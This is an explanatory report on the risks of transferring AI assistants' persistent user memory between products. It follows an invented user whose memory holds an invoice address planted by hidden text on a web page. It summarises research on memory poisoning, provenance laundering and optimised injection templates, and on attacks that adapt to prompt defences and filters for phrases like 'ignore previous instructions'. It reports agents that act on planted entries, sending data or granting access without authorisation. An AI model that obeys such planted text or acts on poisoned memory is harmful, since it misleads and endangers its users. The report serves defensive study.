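# Risks of moving persistent user memory between AI agents and applications

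## How assistants store user memory and how it is moved

Persistent memory is the information about a user that an AI assistant stores and reuses in later conversations, such as the user's job, diet, preferred tone and unfinished projects. Each stored item, called a memory entry, may hold a fact, a preference, a standing instruction such as "always answer in Danish", or an inference that the model drew about the user.

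Until recently, these records stayed with the company that had gathered them. In March 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini, launched tools for importing memory from a competitor's assistant. A memory transfer is any movement of memory entries between applications, whether through a single copy or continuing access. In a transfer, memory moves from the source assistant to the receiving assistant.

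Users want such transfers mainly because starting again is tedious. Android Authority's *Gemini launches memory and chat import feature* pointed out that people tend to stay with one chatbot to keep their memory and chat history. According to the Social Science Research Council's *The Memory Walled Garden* (2025), a longer stay produces a better profile, which makes leaving harder. As a remedy, campaigners propose data portability, a person's right or ability to obtain their data and have it moved to another service. The Data Transfer Initiative's *AI & Data Portability* argues that rivals can hardly compete for a person whose history is held by one company alone, and that users who can leave push companies to compete on quality.

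The Data Transfer Initiative, which works with technology companies, nonprofits and policymakers, sees rising demand for AI portability. *A turning point for AI portability*, which it published in March 2026, cites a well-received hackathon and the many people who give OpenClaw, an AI agent, their local files and login credentials. These are an advocate's observations and can't replace a count of users, but companies' conduct also suggests that demand is rising. The Decoder, a news site, reported that Anthropic released its import tool when users were already looking to leave OpenAI over a military contract. The Initiative also worries about transfers without safeguards and describes OpenClaw users' habits as wildly insecure.

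### The memory cycle

Memory works in three steps: writing, retrieving, and answering with what the system retrieved. The writing step is

M′ = M + W(U, M)

M is the set of entries before a conversation. U is the user's messages and any web page, email or file that the assistant opens during the conversation. W is the writing function, usually a language model instructed to pick out what is worth keeping and rewrite it as short entries, a process known as consolidation. W takes M as an input because it has to compare new material with old entries. The plus sign stands for an update, which can add, replace or delete entries, and M′ is the store after that update.

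Later use follows a second formula:

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

U′ is the material in the later conversation. R is the retrieval function, which selects the entries in M′ that seem relevant to U′. G is the model that generates the output y, which is either an answer or an action such as sending an email.

Suppose a user mentions in March that she has moved from Porto to Lisbon. W replaces "lives in Porto" with "lives in Lisbon". When she asks for a dentist in May, R selects the Lisbon entry and G lists dentists in Lisbon, although she didn't name a city. The process that makes this convenient also creates risks. U contains more than the user's own words, so a stranger's text can end up in M′. If a product retrieves only entries, G doesn't see the conversations they came from, so a mistake by W carries into every answer for which R selects the faulty entry.

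Products differ most in R. The Social Science Research Council distinguishes the memory profile (facts and preferences that a model has explicitly saved) from the chat history (all past conversations). It reports that in October 2025 ChatGPT placed the saved memories and the user's side of roughly the last 20 to 40 conversations into every new conversation, so R hardly depended on the request. Claude had two tools, which the model called as needed, for searching past chats by relevance and by time. Anthropic was then adding an automatic summary of user preferences, and it has since introduced a new version of the feature. The distinction between profile and history also matters for transfers, because some routes carry entries and others carry whole conversations.

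### Mara's forty entries

Mara, an invented user, designs packaging for an electronics company and freelances on the side. She wants to move the 40 entries in her old assistant's memory to a new assistant. Four of the entries matter here, but most are routine: she writes British English, dislikes bullet points and is learning the cello.

One entry gives an address to which the assistant should send Mara's invoices. She never supplied it. It came from a web page about bookkeeping that she had asked the assistant to summarise, which contained hidden text telling any AI system to save the address as hers. This is called prompt injection, in which a model treats text in outside content as an instruction from its user. Another entry records that Mara has an anxiety disorder, which the model inferred from her questions about sleep and a racing heart before meetings. No doctor has diagnosed one.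 A further entry concerns the divorce of her sister, who told Mara about it in confidence and has never used the assistant. The last describes her employer's unreleased product, which Mara mentioned while drafting a presentation.

All four look alike in the store. Each is a short declarative sentence of the same kind as the one about the cello.

### A pasted summary

The simplest way to move memory needs no technical connection between the two companies. The receiving assistant's maker supplies a prompt, and the user pastes it into the source assistant, which writes out what it has stored about the user. The user then copies that text into the receiving assistant, whose model turns it into new entries. When Anthropic's tool appeared, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on 1 March that the feature "is a prompt". In the notation above, the source assistant's answer y becomes the receiving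 assistant's input U. Mara's entries therefore pass through R and G in the source assistant and W in the receiving one, and each step can drop or reword something.

Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes the Claude tool as of December 2026. It works on the web and in the desktop application, on all plans from Free to Enterprise. The user gives the source assistant a supplied prompt that requests every stored memory and anything else it has gathered from past conversations, in the user's own words where possible, without summarising or grouping. The prompt covers instructions about style, personal details, projects, tools, and corrections to the assistant's behaviour. It ends by asking the assistant to confirm that the list is complete, which is a weak check because the same model wrote the list.

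The user then pastes the result into Claude's settings and presses a button. Claude extracts what it treats as key information and stores it as separate entries, which the user can review in a memory panel. Anthropic still labels the import experimental and warns that Claude may fail to take in some memories. It also says that Claude's memory focuses on work, so personal details unrelated to work may not be kept. This focus serves Mara poorly, because her sister's divorce and the supposed anxiety disorder are the most likely to be lost, while a work-focused memory would tend to keep the planted invoice address and the unreleased product.

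Users can move their memories out of Claude by copying the text from the memory panel, or by asking Claude in a chat to write out its memories verbatim and copying the reply.

Google's version uses the same method with a different prompt. The prompt that 9to5Google reproduced tells the source assistant to go through past conversations and "sum up what you know about me", so the user exports a summary. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, the user pastes this summary into a field in the settings, and Gemini opens a new chat thread and draws on its content in later conversations. The tool is for adults with personal Google accounts, and Google's *Transfer your history to Gemini* adds that personalisation must be switched on. Google has no work filter like Anthropic's. Its launch announcement, *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026), gives interests, a sibling's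 name and the place where the user grew up as examples of what carries over, so details about Mara's sister could carry over too.

The source assistant keeps the original store and the conversations behind the entries, because copying text out of a chat deletes nothing. Claude's format carries only the content of each entry and, if available, a date. It has no field for where an entry came from, so after the move the invoice address looks like something Mara said.

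Mara can inspect the transfer more easily on this route than on any other, because all of it passes through her clipboard as plain text. She can delete lines before pasting. She can also change the prompt beforehand so that the source assistant leaves out sensitive information, as Anthropic suggests. However, she may not read 40 entries closely enough to spot a wrong address. Both companies also receive the text, one as a chat in her old account and the other as an import. Since November 2026, Gemini users have also had a summary page where they can view, edit and delete what Gemini has retained from earlier conversations, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Google Gemini macht mit Memory Summary Nutzerdaten einsehbar*.

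Gemini's import tools are now available in parts of Europe. At launch on 26 March, Sanglaji excluded the European Economic Area (the EU with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the United Kingdom and Switzerland. On 29 April, Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* announced the import for British consumer accounts, along with a memory setting that is on by default. heise online's *Google expands Gemini in Germany with personalization features* reported the import for Germany that spring, along with a limited version of personalisation for the EEA, and The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* described the rollout as European. The help page still listed all three territories as excluded on 30 April, so it was evidently out of date. Switzerland's status is unclear, since neither Google's British announcement nor heise online's report mentions it.

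### An uploaded archive

The second route moves conversations. Most large services let users request a copy of their data, and Gemini accepts such copies from other assistants. Google directs ChatGPT users to the data controls in the settings and Claude users to the privacy settings, where they can also choose a date range. The old provider emails a download link, and the user saves the ZIP file and uploads it to Gemini. Gemini accepts up to five files a day, each no larger than 5 GB, and may need a day to process them. The old chats then appear in Gemini's menu with a special icon, and the user can search and continue them. Google was still promoting the feature on 19 November 2026 in *How to transfer your chat history into Gemini* (2026).

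Importing chat history moves far more than pasting a summary. Google says that the text of the chats transfers, but images and files generated in the old application do not, and project files have to be uploaded separately. Mara's new assistant would therefore receive the late-night questions from which the old one inferred an anxiety disorder, along with everything she typed about her sister and the product. Even if she deleted the four entries from her old memory, the new assistant could recreate most of them from the chats. PPC Land's *Gemini brings memories and chat import to UK users* says that months of history also carry over how a user has framed problems, and that Gemini adopts that framing wholesale.

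Mara can open the archive and read it, but she is unlikely to proofread years of conversation and more likely to search it after the import. Google lets her delete a single imported chat or every chat from one archive. Uploading the same history again adds new conversations and overwrites the earlier copies.

The receiving company can inspect much of what a user imports. Google saves imported and continued chats in the user's activity record and uses them to improve its services, including by training AI models. Human reviewers read some saved Gemini chats, and Google keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years, according to Dobler (2026), in *Gemini trainiert mit gespeicherten Chats*. PPC Land noted that the British announcement omitted how Gemini processes and retains an uploaded archive.

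Users can also move their archives to agents outside the large providers. Fabric, a company affiliated with the Data Transfer Initiative, has published an open-source tool that runs on the user's own computer and converts full ChatGPT archives and Instagram stories into context for agents such as OpenClaw. The agent can then use the history without logging in to the original accounts. The Social Science Research Council objects that an archive stops reflecting the user's activity from the moment of export, a limitation that is tolerable for someone changing assistants once but makes the archive useless to someone who works with several at the same time.

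### A shared memory store

People who use several assistants can connect them to a shared memory store that multiple agents or applications read from and write to. The assistants usually connect through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets an AI application use outside tools and databases. The AI application is the client, and the program that provides the data is the server.

Typically, the user first connects an assistant to a memory server and signs in. The protocol supports OAuth, a sign-in standard that gives the assistant a limited, revocable access token instead of the user's password. When the user makes a request, the assistant queries the server for matching entries, and the model answers with those entries in its context. If the conversation yields something new, the assistant writes it to the store. In the notation, every connected application works on the same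 M, but each uses its own G and often its own W.

The Social Science Research Council describes two ways for applications to share memory. In a central design, the applications keep no memory of their own and use a single memory bank. In a federated design, each application keeps its own memory and answers queries from the others. Both are technically feasible, but in October 2025 neither existed for the big assistants, because OpenAI and Anthropic offered no programming interface to their built-in memories. None of the five memory servers that the Council examined could use the chat history saved in ChatGPT or Claude, although one supported the history of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. For most users, the shared store therefore began without the memory they had already built up.

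Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a workshop held that March with the Gates Foundation, Mozilla Foundation and AWS, proposes a fuller architecture. Its store holds readable entries, each with a timestamp, source, category and confidence level. A policy service checks each application's token and permitted categories, and a router then selects the smallest set of entries the task requires. Another component logs every access and change. The proposal also calls for keeping facts the user declared strictly separate from inferences a model drew, which the user should be able to see and correct. Under such a system, Mara's bookkeeping application could receive the invoice address and nothing about her sister, and the anxiety entry would at least be marked as a model's guess.

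With a shared store, most of the memory stays in place and small portions move continually. Each application sees the entries it receives, and whoever runs the store may be able to see all of them. Mara doesn't transfer the entries herself, so she depends on a log, if there is one, to see what moved. If one careless application writes a planted address into the store, the address is immediately available to every other application with access to that category. A correction becomes available just as quickly, which is an advantage over keeping four or five separate copies, but somebody has to notice the error first.

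### Direct transfer between providers

The remaining method is a direct transfer between providers. The user requests the transfer and confirms their identity, and the source provider sends the data to the receiving provider, so the user doesn't have to download a file or paste text. European data protection law already provides for such transfers, but the Data Transfer Initiative wrote in March 2026 that they remained "a work in progress, with few exceptions". It doubts that technical difficulty is still a plausible excuse. Neither Anthropic's nor Google's import tool connects to the other company's systems, so users must move the data themselves.

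The data that would move depends on the format the two companies share. The Data Transfer Initiative has published a specification for conversation exports that covers messages, context and metadata. Under its principles for AI, a transfer would include the personal data that a service uses to tailor its behaviour to one user, but not training data, model weights or anything else unrelated to that user. By this standard, all 40 of Mara's entries would move, because each one shapes how the assistant responds to her. A structured format could also carry details that pasted text loses, such as the source of an entry, if the old assistant recorded them.

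Both companies could inspect the data, but Mara would see only what they chose to show her. She would have less chance to catch the invoice address than with a pasted list. She would also have more reason to care who receives the data, which is why the Initiative wants each party to vet the other before sensitive data moves.

Banking has used a similar system for years. Open banking lets other firms access a customer's bank data or initiate payments, with the customer's permission, through a bank's programming interface. A budgeting application, for instance, can read a customer's transactions with an access token and never handles the password. Bank records are easier to move than memory entries in one respect. A transaction records an event that happened, with an amount, a date and a counterparty, while a memory entry may record only an inference. Mara's file, for example, lists an anxiety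 disorder because a language model inferred that she probably had one.

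## How a memory entry loses its origin when it is rewritten

The invoice address in Mara's file is even less well supported than the anxiety disorder, because it came from a stranger's web page. Each step of a transfer makes the error harder to find.

### From the web page to the new assistant

When Mara asked for a summary of the bookkeeping page, the application passed the page to the model as tool output, separate from her own messages, so the source was still on record. Consolidation then reduced the conversation to short sentences that would make sense on their own. The instructions for this step can forbid recording sources. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt inspired by Mem0, a widely used memory tool. The prompt instructs the model to write one concise declarative sentence per entry and not to add provenance metadata, meaning a record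 of where the entry came from. "Mara's invoices go to this address" would satisfy that prompt without mentioning the page or its hidden command.

The export rewrites the entry a second time, and the import rewrites it again. Anthropic's request for the user's own words doesn't help, because nothing in the entry indicates that these words were never Mara's. With 1 for the old assistant and 2 for the new one, and leaving aside what the stores already held, the chain is

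M₁ = W₁(page, chat)

y = G₁(export prompt, M₁)

M₂ = W₂(y)

Only the first memory write (W₁) has the page as an input. If W₁ leaves out the source, the export step (G₁) can't restore it unless the old assistant also searches the original conversation. The new assistant's memory write (W₂) has only the pasted text to work from.

| Stage | Form of the address | Who can still trace it |
|---|---|---|
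| Page in the conversation | Hidden text telling AI systems to save it | The old assistant, because the application marks the page as tool output |
| Entry in the old store | A statement about Mara's invoices | The old company, if it kept the conversation and a link to it |
| Exported summary | One line in a list | Mara, if she notices that she never gave the address |
| Entry in the new store | The same statement, perhaps reworded | Nobody at the new company, which knows only that the entry came from an import |

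### How often rewriting hides the source

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) named this failure, in which consolidation rewrites outside text as if it came from the user's own history. The rewritten entry keeps the part that can trigger an action but loses the record of its source, which should have limited its authority.

The experiment, published in July 2026, splits an agent's work into two tasks. In Task A, the agent reads material that an attacker controls, such as a web page or an email, and a model consolidates it into memory. In Task B, the agent retrieves the entry during other work and may take a high-risk action that the user never authorised. In one example, a web page contains a note about resuming a workflow named PM-A011 when setting up monitors. The memory writer stores this as "user workflow memory", which later gives the agent an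 apparent reason to run the workflow.

The researchers measured two rates. The laundering rate is the share of malicious cases in which the stored entry presents outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or a confirmation. The attack success rate is the share in which the agent carries out the unauthorised action in Task B. Six open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters wrote the entries. On 96 malicious cases derived from AgentDojo, a test suite with banking, Slack, travel and office tools, the laundering rate ranged from 0.958 to 1.000. The attack success rate on the same cases was much lower, from 0.052 to 0.490. It reached 0.933 on 30 synthetic cases when the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, wrote the entries.

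The gap between the two rates matters when a user changes assistants, because an entry that never caused harm in the old assistant remains in the store, and the user may export it to an assistant with different tools and fewer checks.

Zhan and colleagues used stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found a lower rate. They built 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user stated a claim; in the other, the same claim appeared only in a tool result or an assistant's suggestion, and the user never adopted it. They tested seven memory prompts with each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model stored at least one unadopted claim with more authority than its source allowed, and in the remaining one it stored none of these claims. In one case, a tool result mentioned a third-party report about the user's home city, and Gemini 3.1 Pro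 stored "The user's home city is Asterhaven."

Across all combinations, the models upgraded 17.8% of the unadopted claims. This rate is low mainly because they left 74.0% of the claims out of memory. They upgraded just over two thirds of the claims they did store. The rate also varied widely by type of claim. The models turned 39.1% of third-party reports into facts about the user and 34.2% of outside procedures into standing rules, but only 3.3% of outside suggestions into user preferences. A web page is therefore more likely to introduce a false fact, such as Mara's invoice address, than a false preference.

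Xu and colleagues used smaller models and wrote their outside texts as attacks, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. When Zhan and colleagues required the models to store the claim, the models upgraded it in 55.8% of cases. Adding an instruction to preserve the speaker and any doubt cut this to 9.9%. Neither study tested the export prompts that Anthropic and Google supply, so the rate for a real transfer is unknown.

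Text filters are a poor remedy because they search for wording that consolidation has already removed. Xu and colleagues tried a prompt filter that searches entries for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", but attack success on the synthetic cases stayed at 0.933. A content filter that blocks entries mentioning links, payments, passwords or deletions lowered it to 0.200, but also blocked half of the legitimate actions. On another 30 cases with more indirect wording, the content filter stopped no attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. A filter strict enough to remove Mara's false address would probably remove a genuine one too.

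Asking a model to infer the source from the entry's text did no better. In tests based on recorded AgentDojo runs, a strict version blocked every legitimate action, and a permissive version let 98.4% of the attacks through.

### Lost doubts and conditions

Rewriting can also make an entry sound more certain than the original message. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, a casual remark that a fictional employee, Alice, had been promoted to admin. Both products stored the promotion as fact for all five phrasings tested. A control store that kept each message verbatim preserved the tentative wording.

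Kwon then put the false claim directly in the prompts of five models that decided access requests. A flat statement that Alice was an admin led to unauthorised access in 81% of requests. The rate was the same when the claim came with a forged reference to the "system of record" and, on most models, when it was attributed to an unnamed user. Adding "probably" lowered the rate to between 0 and 40%, depending on the model. The agents responded far more to the confidence of the wording than to the source it named, and even "reportedly" had no effect on four of the five models.

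This failure can happen without an attacker. In one test, Alice had been an admin but lost the role in a session that the store never received. Mem0 and LangMem both kept the old fact, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. In a separate test, an instruction to preserve hedges reduced wrong grants from 45% to 10%. Kwon's scenarios are artificial and few, so the percentages illustrate the mechanism but can't be used to estimate how often it occurs in use. For Mara, the same mechanism could turn "may be anxious before meetings" into "has an anxiety disorder".

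Rewriting can also remove the conditions attached to a fact. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested four memory systems on rules that hold only under stated circumstances. In one text, a man named Thorne starts building clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The stored entries included the automatons and a motivation chart but not the threshold, so the model guessed when a question put his motivation at 5. In a harder version of the test, which spread each rule over three sentences, all four systems compressed the text too much. Using stronger models inside the memory systems generally didn't improve the results. Storing the text verbatim avoided this error but made scattered facts harder to retrieve.

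Some conditions in a memory entry set its scope, meaning the purposes and applications for which it is valid. Suppose Mara told her old assistant that her sister had spoken about the divorce in confidence. A summary that mentions the divorce but not that it was discussed in confidence is accurate, but the new assistant would have no reason to be discreet. A rewrite of the entry about her employer's unreleased product could just as easily drop the word "unreleased".

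These losses become more likely each time an entry is rewritten. *KV-LTM* (2026) cites another preprint's finding that three rounds of compression lost 54% of a project's constraints. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5.4 on 19 puzzles that it could solve perfectly without memory. Its accuracy fell sharply when it repeatedly consolidated its experience of the puzzles, even though correct solutions were available at every step. Those memories were about methods for solving tasks, so the result is only indirect evidence about personal profiles.

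### A limit on what an entry may authorise

Xu and colleagues propose keeping the origin label outside the text, where the memory-writing model can't alter it. Each entry becomes a record with six fields: its content, source, trust level, history of changes, risk labels and a flag for outside origin. The platform assigns trust based on the channel the information came through, so text from a web page counts as external even if it contains the words "confirmed by the user".

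Their rule, source-authority non-amplification, lets rewriting preserve information but never raise its authority:

auth(q, m) ≤ min { auth(o) : o ∈ supp(q) }

Here m is a memory entry and q is a claim within it that matters for an action, such as the recipient of an email. The set supp(q) contains the observations that support the claim, and auth gives the level of authority. The levels, from lowest to highest, are

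unknown < external < trusted tool < user history < user-confirmed < system

Suppose consolidation merges the address from the web page with Mara's remark that she sends invoices on the first of the month. The date keeps the authority of user history, while the address is still treated as external. The rule is deliberately cautious, so even if Mara and a web page had both supplied the address, and the platform had linked both sources to the claim, the address would count as external until she confirmed it. Confirmation raises a claim's authority only for the same user, target, type of risk and scope.

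Before the agent uses a tool, a program called the action gate compares the authority of the relevant entries with the risk of the action.

| Type of action | Examples | Minimum authority |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Searching, inspecting a page | External |
| Navigation | Opening a saved workflow or an account | User history |
| Outside effect | Sending an email, posting, deleting a file | User-confirmed |
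| Purchase | Checkout, booking, payment | User-confirmed |
| Credentials | Changing a password | User-confirmed |

If Mara asks her old assistant to email this month's invoice without naming a recipient, the model takes the address from memory and proposes a call to the email tool. The gate matches the recipient to the stored entry and finds that its source is external. Sending an email requires user-confirmed authority, so the gate stops the call and the assistant has to ask her. The assistant could still use the address in a search, perhaps to find out who owns it. If Mara had confirmed a different address, that wouldn't help, because the gate checks the particular recipient. If several entries match, the gate applies the lowest authority among them.

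With correct labels, the gate blocked every unauthorised high-risk action in the researchers' tests and allowed the confirmed legitimate ones. This result largely follows from the design, because the gate enforced a fixed policy using labels supplied by the experiment. The tests with damaged labels are more informative about deployment. When 20% of the source labels were missing, attacks still failed, but the success rate for legitimate actions fell to 81.4%. When the researchers forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

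Findings by Zhan and colleagues support keeping labels separate from text. Their agents took the prohibited action in 50.3% of cases when the entry omitted its source, and in 40.5% when the entry stated its source in words. When the entries that stated their source also had correct authority labels attached, the rate was 2.7%.

Ordinary software errors can remove provenance labels. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports that an early version of its consolidation step rebuilt the metadata of merged entries from a fixed list of fields, silently deleting any provenance that wasn't on the list. An automated test now checks that the count of supporting cases survives every merge.

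### A pasted summary without labels

The gate works in Mara's old assistant only if that assistant recorded where the address came from. It is harder to make the gate work in the new assistant, because the pasted summary has no origin labels for any of her 40 entries.

A system can reconstruct authority labels while the original conversation is available. Zhan and colleagues had a model identify the message that best supported each of 4,453 stored entries, and a program converted the role of that message's sender into an authority label. These labels matched the reference labels in 98.7% of cases. In the full test, the rate of unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero, and the completion rate for authorised tasks barely changed.

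After the paste, however, the only conversation the new assistant has is one long message from Mara. The labelling policy that Zhan and colleagues used treats direct user statements as authorised, so it would authorise all 40 entries, including the address. Xu and colleagues' policy treats a missing source as unknown, which is below the level required even for reading, so Mara's interest in the cello couldn't justify a search for cello teachers. Both policies treat all the entries alike because the text offers no reliable basis for separating them.

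*CAPTURE* (2026) describes a related dilemma within a single agent: an agent that trusts its memory can be manipulated, while "one that distrusts it stops learning". The proposed solution estimates whether a change in preferences is authentic, and most of its benefit comes from training a model to track changes over time. Such a model has little to track in a pasted summary because all the entries arrive at once.

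The new assistant could choose an intermediate level and treat the whole import as user history. The gate would still require Mara's confirmation before the assistant sent an invoice to the planted address. It would also require confirmation for genuine addresses, but her preferences for British English and against bullet points would work as before because they involve no tool. This is a reasonable compromise for an assistant that has such a gate. The protection would fail if the company counted her click on the import button as confirmation of all 40 entries. Xu and colleagues' rule excludes this by tying each confirmation to a particular target and risk. To treat the entries differently from one another, the new assistant needs labels that are transferred with them and a way to detect tampering, which signed memory formats are meant to provide.

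### Old notes and a new model

An import also gives one model's notes to another model, which may use them less well even when no entry is hostile. Goyal and Ray (2026) measured this effect in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They created 48 synthetic histories with 160 questions each. The correct answers were random codes, so neither model could know them from training. A program checked the models' answers for exact matches.

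Each model stored the histories in two formats. Free notes were natural-language summaries, in which the model selected the content and wording. Fixed-schema records had set fields, such as a project, the word "deadline" and a date. Each model then answered questions from its own store and from the other model's.

| Model reading free notes | Accuracy with its own notes | Accuracy with the other model's notes | Change in percentage points |
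|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% | +9.91 |
| Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% | −13.28 |

The quality of the notes depended mostly on which model wrote them. Both models scored about 47% with Qwen's notes and well below 40% with Llama's. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes retained 85.6% of the required evidence, compared with 64.5% for Llama's. Goyal and Ray attribute about 80% of the errors with free notes to information lost or damaged during writing. Accuracy with fixed-schema records changed by 0.11 points or less in either direction and stayed above 84%. But the comparison favours the records because the researchers derived the schema from the same kinds of event that the questions covered. Real user memory also includes jokes, half-formed plans and family matters that no schema covers.

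Two of the study's four planned tests missed their five-point threshold. One tested the prediction that free notes would lose more than five points of retained performance after a change of model, averaged over both directions. The estimate was −1.47, a slight gain, because the gain in one direction more than offset the loss in the other. The other tested the prediction that free notes would lose at least five points more than fixed-schema records, and the estimate was −1.51. The study therefore shows that changing models can considerably help or harm free notes, depending on which model wrote them, but not that it harms them on average.

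The two successful tests concerned search and repair. Mixing old and new search indexes gave answers 6.95 points less accurate than rebuilding the whole index. This is a risk for shared memory stores that change their search model gradually. Repairing notes from the raw history gave results 8.90 points better than rewriting the notes alone.

Goyal and Ray counted a repair as successful if it restored at least 90% of the accuracy that the new model achieved with its own notes. Rewriting without the raw history failed for all 48 histories in both directions. With the raw history, Qwen repaired Llama's notes in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of about $0.76 each. Llama repaired none of Qwen's, because every attempt reached the output limit before it finished. In a separate test of rewriting for style, Llama dropped exact identifiers from 46% of the notes it rewrote. An invoice address is this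 kind of detail, so a second rewriting may lose a genuine address as well as preserve a false one.

Larger models may do better on all these measures, but no model can recover a fact that is missing from everything it receives. If Mara pastes a summary, her new assistant doesn't have the raw history. Uploading an archive could supply the missing details and, if the archive included the text of the bookkeeping page, show where the address came from. But it would also give the new company her private conversations.

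## How planted instructions travel with memory

Whoever wrote the bookkeeping page planted an address in Mara's memory without access to her account. This is memory poisoning, which means causing an assistant to store false or hostile content in its memory. An ordinary prompt injection affects only the conversation in which the model reads it, but a poisoned entry can affect every later conversation for which the assistant retrieves it. After an export, it can also affect conversations in an assistant that never opened the page.

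### Three conditions for success

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls one outside text, such as a web page, an email, a shared document or a code repository. The attacker can't read or edit the memory store, doesn't know the assistant's built-in instructions and takes no part in later conversations. The attack begins when the user gives the text to the assistant. The researchers call it sleeper memory poisoning because the planted memory may have no effect until a relevant request comes up.

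Three things have to happen. In the notation of the memory cycle, with *a* for the planted entry:

1. The writing function W stores *a*, so that *a* is in M′.
2. The retrieval function R selects *a* for a later request U′.
3. The model G acts on *a*, so that its output y serves the attacker's aim.

Mara's old assistant has already met the first condition. If it retrieves the address when she asks it to send an invoice, and then sends the invoice there, the attack has succeeded. The success rate is a product:

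P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(acted on | written and retrieved)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each rate counts only the cases that passed the earlier stages. GPT-5.5 provides a worked example. In a test where the planted entries were meant to influence its answers and the later requests were on related subjects, the model wrote all of the entries. The memory system retrieved 95% of them, and the model acted on 61.1% of those:

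1.00 × 0.95 × 0.611 = 0.58

The attack therefore worked in 58% of cases. When Pulipaka and colleagues tested the stages separately, GPT-5.5's rates were 99.8%, 92% and 54%, which multiply to only 49.6%. In the separate test of the last stage, they gave the model the planted entry every time, even if the memory system would not have retrieved it. An entry that closely matches a request is probably both easier to retrieve and more likely to shape the answer, so the stages aren't independent, and multiplying their separate rates gives only a rough estimate.

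### Six models and 700 documents

The attack text came from an automated search. One model drafted candidates and tried them on a small target model, and a critic model explained why some failed. The researchers then ranked the 30 best candidates on two Claude models and kept the top one. This text is a template, so an attacker can insert any target entry and add the result to any document without knowing the victim. A model also rephrased the target entry to resemble requests a user might make later, which is meant to make retrieval more likely.

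The researchers tried the template on 700 pairs, each combining a document with an attacker's goal. The documents included news articles, legal filings, code and patents. In 500 pairs, the goal was to influence what the assistant says, such as by making it favour a brand. In the other 200, the goal was to influence what an agent does, such as by making it upload files to an outside address. In some set-ups, the model could save entries itself with a memory tool, while others used a separate memory manager that read the conversation afterwards.

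With the memory tool, GPT-5.5 stored the planted entry in 99.8% of the cases about answers and 91.5% of those about actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored it in 64.2% and 6.5%, respectively. With a separate manager, the rates fell to 75.0% and 46.5% for GPT-5.5, and to 13.6% and 5.5% for Claude. A cruder attack from earlier research, which hides the goal in a fake user review, worked in fewer than 5% of cases on the GPT models, but it planted 79.0% of the entries about answers on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

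Claude's resistance seems to come partly from the model itself. It stayed comparatively resistant to entries about actions even when the researchers ran it with other companies' more permissive memory set-ups. The surrounding software also matters, since GPT-5.5 stored fewer planted entries with set-ups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's.

To measure what happened later, the researchers took 400 of the goals and started new conversations without the hostile document. Half of the new requests concerned a subject related to the planted entry. The table shows results for related agent tasks. The first three columns of figures come from the separate tests, and the last comes from a run that followed the same cases through all three stages. Some models wrote fewer entries in that run.

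| Model | Written | Retrieved | Acted on when present | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% | not reported |

For entries about answers, the whole attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases when the later request was related. When the request was unrelated, it succeeded in at most 1% of cases for entries about answers and at most 5% for entries about actions. The planted address is therefore most dangerous when Mara is dealing with invoices, which is also when it appears most useful for the task.

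The low rates for unrelated requests depend on a retrieval step that can reject irrelevant entries. Some memory systems always return a fixed number of the closest matches, even when none are relevant. With a store of 40 to 60 entries, about the size of Mara's, such a system returned the planted entries about actions for at least 98% of unrelated tasks.

Agents that didn't act on a planted entry usually didn't mention it either. GPT-5.5 left the entry unused in 108 of 200 agent tasks and explicitly refused in only 12 of those 108. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 49 of the 134 tasks where it left the entry unused. An entry that the agent silently ignores stays in the store, so the user may export it without being warned.

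The researchers also tried some of their successful attacks on the companies' own websites. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 and Claude with Sonnet 4.6 each stored the planted entry in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi K2.6 did so in 22 of 25. The attacks can evidently carry over to live products. But the researchers tested only attacks that had worked before, so these rates don't measure how often a new attack would succeed.

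The study has other limitations. The researchers had to reconstruct parts of the commercial memory systems, sometimes from leaked prompts. They used a language model to judge whether each attack had succeeded. Its judgments matched those of human annotators for 97.5% of agent actions but were less reliable for answers, where the attacker's influence can be subtle.

### Defences in the prompt

The easiest defence to add is an instruction telling the assistant not to save memories from outside content. A basic version barely helped GPT-5.4, which still stored 96.8% of the planted entries about answers. Pulipaka and colleagues then had a program rewrite the instruction repeatedly, using the failures as feedback. The final version lets the assistant save a memory only if the user's own typed message asks for it. It cut the storage rate to zero for GPT-5.4 and 1.2% for GPT-5.5, and both models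 still saved memories when users asked them to.

An attacker who knows about a defence can adapt to it. The researchers reran their search for attack text with the defence switched on. Compared with the optimised instruction, the adapted attack raised the success rate from 6.2% to 64.6% for Kimi K2.6 and from 1.2% to 15.2% for GPT-5.5. The rate stayed at zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

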